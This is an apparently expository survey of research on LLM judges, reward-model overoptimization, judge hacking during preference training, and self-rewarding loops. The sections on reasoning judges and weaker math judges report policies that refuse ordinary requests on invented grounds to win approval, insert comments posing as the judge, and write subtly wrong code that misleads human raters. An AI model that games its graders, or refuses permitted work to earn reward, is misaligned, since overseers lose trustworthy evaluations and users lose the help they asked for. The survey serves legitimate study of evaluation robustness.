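With 1,000 labels and no judge, the margin of error on the generator's accuracy is about 1.9 points either way. The strict judge reduces it to 1.4 and the lenient judge to 1.8. Weak judges tend to be lenient with strong generators, so the realistic saving in labels is well short of half. Even with the strict judge, the margin is too wide to distinguish two models whose accuracies differ by one point.

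The theorem assumes that experts label a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box, without modeling which prompts are difficult for the judge. The factor of two also requires the judge to make at least as many mistakes as the generator. This is reasonable for a weaker judge when judging is about as hard as answering, but not when the judge can run a program to check whether it works. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises to a factor of four.

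In tests on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a gain of more than two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, also a weaker model, the gain was still below two. Having the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts increased the gain, but it remained below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When GPT-4 judged Claude, the gain was below two in each of MMLU's 57 subjects.

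### Borrowing another model's error rates

Labeling responses from every new model is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the judge's TPR and TNR once and reuse them. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing, turns the judge's score back into an accuracy:

accuracy = (judge's score + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

In the example at the start of this section, using the older model's rates for both models gives the correct 70% for the older model but 67.7% for the newer one, which really solves 80%. The newer model's false deficit grows from 1.5 points to 2.3. The correction divides by Youden's J, here 0.65, which magnifies any error from using the wrong rates, and the magnification is greater when the judge is worse.

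Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead from two judges:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
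| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

With shared rates, the correction made the error much larger, and the confidence intervals excluded the true value. With separate rates, the intervals were more than 90 points wide. Only PPI++ ranked the models correctly, and it exaggerated the lead. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were nearly uninformative. Both judges are larger than the models they judged, so this kind of failure can happen even when the generator doesn't outperform its judge.

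Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between them. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates across models, but sharing them can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, where the two generators were almost equally accurate, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. Estimates using shared rates still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

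Another way to save labels is to allow a biased estimate, which also puts a method outside the theorem's scope. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. It allows only error rates that are plausible given the labeled responses. If the judge accepted 45 of 50 correct responses, for instance, its TPR would have to lie between roughly 83% and 93%. This can introduce some bias, but it keeps a small sample from producing wild estimates.

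The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, roughly as much as 40% more labels would. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues still take their labels from the model they are evaluating, so a new model needs new labels.

### Predicting strength from correct answers

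Older models can, at least sometimes, estimate how capable newer ones are without new labels. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this on problems so easy for current models that scores no longer separate them. The judge reads two models' full transcripts for the same problem, both ending in a correct answer, and picks the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders.

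The study groups models by the half-year of their release. The judge is one of the three strongest models from the previous half-year, and the models from that period, whose abilities are known, serve as references. Comparisons between references show how the judge's preferences relate to ability:

log(wins / losses) = k · (difference in ability).

Suppose k is 2, so a model one unit more capable than another wins 88% of comparisons. If a new model wins 73% of its comparisons with a reference model whose ability is 1.0, its log-odds of winning are 1, and its estimated ability is 1.0 + 1/2 = 1.5. The method averages these estimates over reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge's preferences track ability closely.

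The researchers checked the estimates against the new models' results on harder problems, which the judge never saw. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, a typical miss of about half a unit. Guessing the references' average ability gave an error of 1.37, a typical miss of about 1.2 units. Having the judge rate one transcript at a time gave 1.01, and predicting from features such as length and hedging words gave 0.86, so the judge was not just rewarding length.

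The error from pairwise judging also didn't rise detectably in any of the four subjects (science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity) as the new models got further ahead of the strongest reference. In programming, pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with the models' reasoning hidden.

The method failed on the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. For mathematics in early 2025, the error was 0.24 on three ordinary models and 6.20 on five reasoning models. The judge underestimated the reasoning models' ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning text lowered the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was probably not the whole problem.

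These models were also much better at mathematics, but another test points to distribution shift as a cause. In science, the error for early-2026 models rose from 0.25 with references from late 2025 to 10.39 with references from 2023. The researchers also ran the method backward, on models older than the references. Models two half-years from the references were harder to place than models one half-year away, and whether they were older or newer made no detectable difference. Older models are generally weaker, so a capability gap in the new model's favor can't explain the errors in placing them.

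The results also depend on how easy the problems are. In the main test, a problem counted as easy if the three strongest references solved it. When every model had to solve it, the method's error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's, and in science the method did no better than the baseline. The advantage held up best in programming and cybersecurity, where models can reach the same result in very different ways.

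### Recognizing strength and catching errors

One example from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* shows why this success doesn't contradict the earlier findings about missed errors. Two models answered a physics question correctly. The weaker one, gpt-oss-20b, recalled the standard result that a certain matrix has eigenvalues +1 and −1. The stronger one, GLM-5.2, derived it, but wrote along the way that the squares of the eigenvalues add up to 1 instead of 2. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, missed this mistake and praised GLM-5.2's rigor, but it still picked the stronger model whichever answer came first.

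A judge can recognize the stronger model from signs that usually go with ability, such as a full derivation. It can misjudge many individual transcripts and still rank the models correctly, because the method averages over up to 100 problems and several references, and comparing with known models corrects for consistent bias. Catching an error is harder because the judge has to be right about one particular response, and the same signs of ability can make that response more convincing.

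The method also avoids new labels by assuming, as the shared error rates approach does, that what held for older models will hold for the new one. This assumption was correct for most models released half a year later but failed for the first reasoning models. Without results on harder problems, the researchers would have had no direct way to tell whether it held for a given model.

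## Online preference training against a judge the policy outgrows

A judge's errors on a leaderboard don't change the models being ranked, but in online preference training its verdicts are used to update the policy, and it then has to grade the updated policy's outputs. A policy can start out no better than its judge and overtake it partway through a single run.

### The training loop

Online direct preference optimization (DPO) repeats four steps:

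1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The judge picks the better one.
3. An update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable.
4. The updated policy writes two responses to the next prompt.

The update takes a small step toward minimizing the same loss that trains a reward model, with DPO's implicit reward as the score. Ordinary DPO uses this loss on a fixed set of comparisons and never samples new responses. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary DPO with an online version on four artificial tasks with 50,000 comparisons each. The online version used the comparisons to train a reward model, which then judged the policy's new responses. It did better on all four tasks, including one where the goal was to fit as many different nouns as possible into 50 tokens. On that task it averaged 33.2, compared with 12 for ordinary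 DPO.

Reinforcement learning follows the same loop with scores instead of choices. In a common method called GRPO, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each of them. Each response then gets an

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, within limits on how much can change at once. If the judge accepts only one response of eight, that response has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of the six has an advantage of about 0.5. A rare acceptance therefore changes the policy a lot, whether or not the judge was right to accept the response.

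In both methods, the judge grades *on-policy* responses, meaning those from the current version of the policy. These responses change throughout the run, while the judge usually stays the same.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge picks the better response of a pair with probability q, and its errors are random. A correct label pushes the policy toward the better response, and a wrong label pushes it just as hard the other way. The average push is

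q · push − (1 − q) · push = (2q − 1) · push.

A judge that is right 90% of the time provides 80% of a perfect judge's signal, one that is right 75% of the time provides half, and one that is right 60% of the time provides a fifth. The average update still points the right way as long as the judge is right more than half the time, so random errors mostly make training slower. Noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so a judge that is right 75% of the time needs roughly four times as many pairs as a perfect one, and one that is right 60% of the time needs about 25 times as many.

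In DPO, the factor 2q − 1 is exact only while the policy has no preference between the two responses. After that, the average push toward the better response is proportional to q − sigmoid(Δ), where Δ is the implicit reward of the better response minus that of the worse one. The push reaches zero when sigmoid(Δ) = q, so random errors also limit how strongly the policy learns to prefer the better response. In reinforcement learning with accept-or-reject verdicts, random errors multiply the difference in average score between correct and wrong responses by TPR + TNR − 1, which is Youden's J, the same factor by which they shrink a lead on a leaderboard.

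Systematic errors do more damage. Suppose another judge is also right on 75% of pairs, but all its mistakes come from picking the worse response whenever it sounds more confident. Every such pair pushes the policy toward confident wrong answers, and no other pair counteracts this. As the policy writes more of these answers, the judge gets more pairs wrong and its accuracy drops below 75%, even though both judges would have scored the same on a test before training.

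Averaging several verdicts removes random errors but leaves systematic ones, which is probably why majority voting didn't help gpt-oss-20b grade proofs.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimize a policy against an imperfect reward model before true quality starts to fall. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the *gold judge*, the standard that an experiment treats as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n responses.

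They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

ln(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy).

For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the gold scores closely followed two curves:

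- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality rises faster at first with a larger α and turns down sooner with a larger β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from results up to n = 1,000 and checked it at n = 60,000.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
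| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d where the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to β. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.40, the policy peaks at a KL divergence of 20 with a gold score of 1.8. Lowering β to 0.35 raises the KL divergence at the peak to 41 and the score to 2.2.

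Larger proxies gave better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, so the improvement came from a lower β. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the proxy's scores were too high by almost the same amount for both. This is weak evidence because it covers only two policy sizes, and both models are now very old.

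The fall after the peak is a sign of systematic errors. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, each extra point from the proxy would bring an expected

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

points of gold score. With equal variances that is half a point. The gold score would lag behind the proxy's but never fall.

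Developers often penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point by subtracting from its reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, although they warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

How far a policy can safely move also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit from a simplified model, in which the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

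σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. Data help only slowly: increasing pM from a thousand to a million raises the limit by less than 40%. The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in the gold scores.

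The proof assumes that someone picks the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps collecting comparisons on the responses the policy currently favors.

### Updating the reward model during training

Singhal and colleagues tested that approach. They first checked how often a fixed reward model agreed with the true reward on pairs of on-policy responses. On most of their artificial tasks, its accuracy fell during training, at some points to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

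The D2PO method periodically pauses to get true labels for a few of the policy's recent pairs, usually those whose two responses the reward model scores most similarly. These labels update both the reward model and the policy. Between pauses, the reward model labels many more pairs. In the noun task, D2PO used 2,600 true labels, 1,000 of them collected during training, and another 16,000 labels from the reward model.

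With these updates, the reward model stayed better than chance and became more accurate on some tasks. The original reward model often did worse at the same points in training. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the decline, that a better policy writes two responses of similar quality, which any judge would find harder to compare.

The benefit was less clear in a more realistic test, where Llama 2 7B answered ordinary chat prompts and another reward model served as the gold judge. Updating improved the reward model's accuracy early in training, but by less than on the artificial tasks. It did not consistently improve results on a separate chat benchmark.

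D2PO addresses distribution shift, as does retraining a judge on a fixed set of newer responses. D2PO depends on labelers who can still tell which of the policy's answers is right.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, tried to adapt a reward model without any new labels. Their method, DIAL, trains the reward model to order the old, labeled pairs correctly and to represent old and new responses in similar ways. A small additional network estimates how far apart the two sets of representations are, and training reduces that distance. If a good new response ends up close to the good old ones, it should get a similar score.

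During reinforcement learning, Wu and Choudhury repeated this after every pass through the prompts, using fresh responses from the policy as the new set. The prompts were questions that might be harmful, and the policy had to learn which to answer and which to refuse. The policy learned faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions.

Matching the representations doesn't guarantee that the reward model has learned the right standard. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a task that rewards picking the odd one out. A reward model that has only seen a vegetable among fruits might learn to avoid fruit. It could then match the set it has seen to one with a fruit among vegetables, where that rule picks the wrong item.

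DIAL also helped little when the new material was much more complex. A reward model trained on short pieces of student essays had a correlation of 0.52 with human scores for whole essays. DIAL raised this to 0.58, but training on labeled whole essays gave 0.86. A reward model can learn what the new writing looks like from unlabeled responses, but not which of it is good.

### Reasoning judges and a gold judge that fails

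A fixed judge might do better if it reasoned before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions with no answer key. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores, some immediately and others after reasoning, then used GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

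Every judge that scored without reasoning led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it.

The gold scores kept rising with most of the reasoning judges. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set before policy training, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

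| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on the fixed test set hardly predicted how well the trained policies scored. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet policies trained against one scored low and policies trained against the other scored high. Unlike the others, the successful judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Longer reasoning also helped. Policies trained against an 8B judge that reasoned for about 980 tokens received higher scores from the gold judge than policies trained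 against versions that used 200 or 43.

But when Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring responses, they found that the Llama 3.1 8B policy had stopped doing the tasks. It refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and added text to convince the judge that refusing was correct. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them followed this pattern. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but the gold judge still gave these responses high scores.

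The policy also fooled other judges. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1, it scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. The rise in gold scores is therefore poor evidence that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably picks up its blind spots too, so a policy that learns to fool the imitator may also fool the gold judge. The judges without reasoning may look worse partly because the tricks that worked on them didn't work on the gold judge.

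This result also shows that a policy can hack its reward without being more capable than its judge. An 8B policy fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which are far stronger models. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves avoid this problem only because their setup defines the gold judge's score as the truth.

The problem remains when people are the gold standard. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes how ordinary training on human feedback can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. The researchers gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right, and compared their verdicts with the known answers before and after training. On programming tasks, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed all the tests the evaluators designed. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common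 errors that people look for.

### A weaker judge in mathematics

Mathematics problems with known answers don't need a gold judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used such problems to train a policy in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and didn't see the correct answers. It gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that were favorable.

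The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below this and soon overtook the judge, reaching 72.6%. Its accuracy then declined while its reward kept rising. Training on the correct answers instead raised accuracy to 77.3%. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers fell steadily during the run, and averaging eight verdicts didn't prevent this.

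The policy had learned to write to influence the judge as well as to solve the problem. It used authoritative language, skipped steps and added comments written as if by the judge or another participant. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The hacking started sooner when the judge saw two solutions at once, because it chose between them partly for reasons other than correctness. It also started sooner when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself.

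The paper concludes that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. But both experiments used the same policy, so weakening the judge also widened the capability gap. The faster hacking could be due to the judge's own weakness or to the gap. Similarly, the decline within a run could be due to the gap or to longer training, since the policy had trained for longer by the time it was well ahead of the judge.

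### The judge's ability or the capability gap?

To separate the two, an experiment must change the judge while keeping the gap about the same. Wang (2026) attempted this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using small models and grade-school mathematics. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of the held-out problems. Most of the judges were at least as large as the policy. They answered yes or no without reasoning, and none saw a reference answer.

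Because these judges were mostly the stronger models, Wang measured the gap as the judge's lead over the policy:

lead = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. If the gap determines how fast hacking develops, a judge with a larger lead should hold out longer. Wang tracked what fraction of its original true negative rate (TNR) each judge lost as training went on. These are the results for four combinations, all with Qwen2.5 judges:

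| Policy | Judge | Judge's lead at the start | Steps until the judge lost half its TNR | TNR lost late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 98% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 65% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 41% |

The 1.5B judge of the 0.5B policy and the 7B judge of the 1.5B policy had similar leads over their policies, but the 7B judge took almost five times as long to lose half its TNR. The 3B judge of the 0.5B policy had the largest lead of the four, but the 7B judge still lasted 3.5 times as long. Both comparisons are evidence against the size of the lead as the main reason some judges lasted longer.

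The full set of 12 combinations is less decisive. The loss of TNR had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with its lead, but the difference between these correlations could be due to chance. The two measures are also hard to separate with only two policies, because the lead is calculated from the AUC and differs from it only by a constant for a given policy. A judge's size didn't reliably predict its resistance either. Against the 0.5B policy, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 37% of their TNR if they were Qwen models, 67% if Llama and 85% if OLMo.

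Wang acknowledges that the experiment has no clean case of a judge weaker than its policy. The Qwen3-0.6B judge was smaller than the 1.5B policy, but it came from a different model family and solved about as many of the problems (58.5%, compared with the policy's 61%). This judge lost 98% of its true negative rate, but the Qwen2.5 judge in the closest comparison lost 96.5%, which left almost no room for a weaker judge to do worse.

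These runs also lacked the initial rise in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed. No judge raised a policy's held-out accuracy by more than 4 points on average, whereas rewarding correct answers raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. The policies mostly learned to write ordinary wrong solutions that the judges accepted. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step is right until the end, where the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

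The judge's ability clearly matters in all of these experiments. Larger reward models took longer to exploit in Gao and colleagues' work, as did larger judges in Liu and colleagues' work and within each model family that Wang tested. Evidence that the gap in ability between policy and judge has a separate effect is much weaker. Gao and colleagues changed the size of the policy with the reward model fixed and saw almost no difference. Wang's results with a fixed judge were mixed: the larger policy exploited the 3B judge later than the smaller one did, but reached the halfway point sooner with the 7B judge. A convincing test would train several policies against one judge, some clearly better than the judge from the start.

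On a more pessimistic view, both factors affect only when the policy starts exploiting the judge's flaws. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong enough optimization will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. The experiments fit this hypothesis, but no experiment has yet used a judge good enough to test it seriously.

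### Forecasting the first exploit

If a fixed judge has flaws, it would help to know in advance which of them a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the observation that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's *exposure* as

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × probability that the judge accepts it.

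If a pattern appears in 2% of the 256 responses in each step and the judge misses it 60% of the time, its exposure is about 3, meaning the policy receives about three undeserved rewards per step.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 known patterns of replies that contain no real mathematical work but that some judges mark as correct. The policy, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, almost never wrote such replies by itself (19 of about 175,000 responses). The researchers therefore added the patterns to its fine-tuning data in different amounts, so that the most common patterns weren't always the ones the judge accepted most often.

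In 12 of the 36 main runs, a pattern took hold during training, and each time it was the pattern with the highest exposure. It was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in 6 of those 12 runs, and the policy's most common pattern in only 2.

Exposure also predicted when a pattern took hold. This happened after the pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time it took. Lyu and colleagues recorded forecasts before training six further runs, and they correctly predicted both the pattern and the range of steps in which it would take hold. They also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, and three of their four forecasts were right. In two of these runs, the rule blocked a pattern that hadn't taken hold before, and the original one took hold again, as forecast. In the other two, the rule blocked the original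 pattern, and they correctly forecast its replacement once.

Every takeover happened on hard problems, which the policy could initially solve only about 17% of the time. The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain this. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit may be the only success in its group of eight, and on average it moved the policy about 2.6 times as much as on an easy problem. A more capable policy may therefore gain less from a known exploit, because it solves more problems honestly. However, Lyu and colleagues didn't test stronger policies, and their hard and easy problems came partly from different sources.

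The judges in this study had the reference answers. The six that Lyu and colleagues measured graded the policy's ordinary answers with a balanced accuracy of 93–99%, but this did little to protect them from exploitation. One judge that scored 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from scored 93.3% and was exploited in one. Wang, by contrast, found that judges with a higher AUC were harder to fool. The two results are compatible because the policies exploited different weaknesses. Wang's policies wrote ordinary wrong solutions, so judges that were better at grading ordinary solutions had an advantage. Lyu and colleagues' policies wrote kinds of replies that barely appeared in the responses used to measure accuracy.

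These forecasts cover only patterns that someone has thought to check. The policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their gold scores rose sharply, and an audit of the starting policy would probably have missed the strategy they found. Even among known patterns, exposure at the start predicts only which one takes hold first. In three of the runs with advance forecasts, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often had replaced the first by step 300. A developer would therefore have to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

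## Self-improvement loops in which the model is its own judge

A fixed judge falls behind as the policy improves. One apparent remedy is to let the policy judge itself, in the hope that whatever makes it a better writer also makes it a better judge. The developer then needs neither new human labels nor a stronger model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found that the evaluator was the bottleneck in every branch of the field. Demonstrated improvement is strongest where a formal checker determines what counts as better, and weakest where the model's own judgment does.

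### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They then ran this loop:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same policy scores each response out of 5, three times, and the average is the reward.
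4. DPO trains the policy to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one.
5. The updated policy takes over both writing and judging.

They went through the loop twice:

| | Before the loop | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with people on which response is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
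| Answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model became a better judge without further training in judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because grading by a rubric is a kind of instruction following, which the loop improved. But agreement rose by only 3 points over two rounds. Training on judging examples drawn from human rankings had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop started.

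Longer answers may partly explain the higher win rate, since LLM judges tend to favor length. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the later versions. The model hardly improved at mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the loop mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

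*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to train judging directly by having the model judge its own judgments. Llama 3 8B writes seven responses to each prompt and eleven judgments of each response. For the response whose scores vary most, the model compares the judgments in pairs and ranks them. DPO then trains it on its best and worst judgments as well as its best and worst responses. To keep answers from getting longer, the method uses the shortest of the top-scoring responses as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser.

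Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 25.5% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding with the same length rule. The paper reports that judging improved too. How the extra step helped is less clear, because the model trained as a judge only in the first two rounds, but its lead over ordinary self-rewarding was 2.3 points after the second round, 0.6 after the third and 4.0 after the fourth.

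The extra step also tends to miss mistakes that the model makes consistently. The model learns to judge from responses on which its eleven judgments disagree. If it makes the same mistake in all eleven, the scores don't vary, so that response is unlikely to be used to train its judging. The method can make the model's judgments more consistent, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

On open-ended tasks, a small model may be an adequate judge of itself. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters judged its own answers to medical and scientific questions. It performed only slightly worse than versions trained with judges of 7 to 30 billion parameters. The small judge may have been good enough, or the policy may have been too small to benefit from a better one.

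### The generation–verification gap

A win rate after training mixes the quality of the judge with other things, such as how well the policy learned from its verdicts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore measured what a model could gain from its own judgments before any training. The model wrote 128 responses to each problem and judged each of them once. The *generation–verification gap* is

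gap = accuracy after filtering or reweighting the responses by the model's judgments − accuracy of all the responses.

This is the gain from filtering described earlier, with one model as both generator and judge. A model that is already right 99% of the time can't gain more than one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a *relative gap*. This is the gain on each problem divided by the largest gain possible on that problem, averaged over all problems.

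On mathematics, the smallest models, such as Qwen2 0.5B, had a gap of zero or less with nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, provided the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, but the absolute gap did not. When one model generated answers and another judged them, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it.

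The type of task mattered at least as much as the size of the model. These are results for Qwen2 models on trivia questions and on small sudoku puzzles with a 4-by-4 grid:

| Model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 29.1% | +0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 41.5% | +0.3 points | 8.8% | +17.0 points |

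A model learns little from checking its own answer to a trivia question, because it either knows the fact or doesn't. A finished sudoku is easier to check, and filtering nearly tripled the 72B model's accuracy on these puzzles. The smaller models gained nothing because they couldn't check the solutions reliably.

Song and colleagues also repeated the process, training Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for all sizes. Accuracy after the first round could rise by more than the gap predicted, because the models had learned to put their answers in the required format.

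### Why the gains run out

In an invented example, a policy solves 60% of its problems and judges its own responses with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 40%. Out of 1,000 responses, it accepts 540 of the 600 correct ones and 240 of the 400 wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted responses are correct, compared with 60% of all responses, so the gap is about 9 points.

In a later round, the policy solves 80% of the problems but has become a more lenient judge, with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 20%. It accepts 760 of the 800 correct responses and 160 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the accepted responses, 82.6% are correct, so the gap over the 80% solve rate is under 3 points.

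The gap declined partly because there was less left to gain. With the original TPR and TNR, the gap at 80% would still have been 5.7 points. The relative gap separates this effect from the effect of the judge's leniency. It fell from 23% to 13%, but would have risen to 29% with the original rates, so the judge's leniency explains the whole fall.

There is a simple way to see what continued improvement requires. Filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong responses by

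TPR / (1 − TNR).

This factor is 1.5 in the earlier round and about 1.2 in the later one. If it stayed at 1.5, and the policy learned to reproduce its accepted responses exactly, accuracy would rise from 60% to 69%, then 77%, then 84%, and would keep approaching 100%. So if a loop stalls well short of 100%, either the factor has fallen toward 1 or the policy is failing to learn from what the judge accepts.

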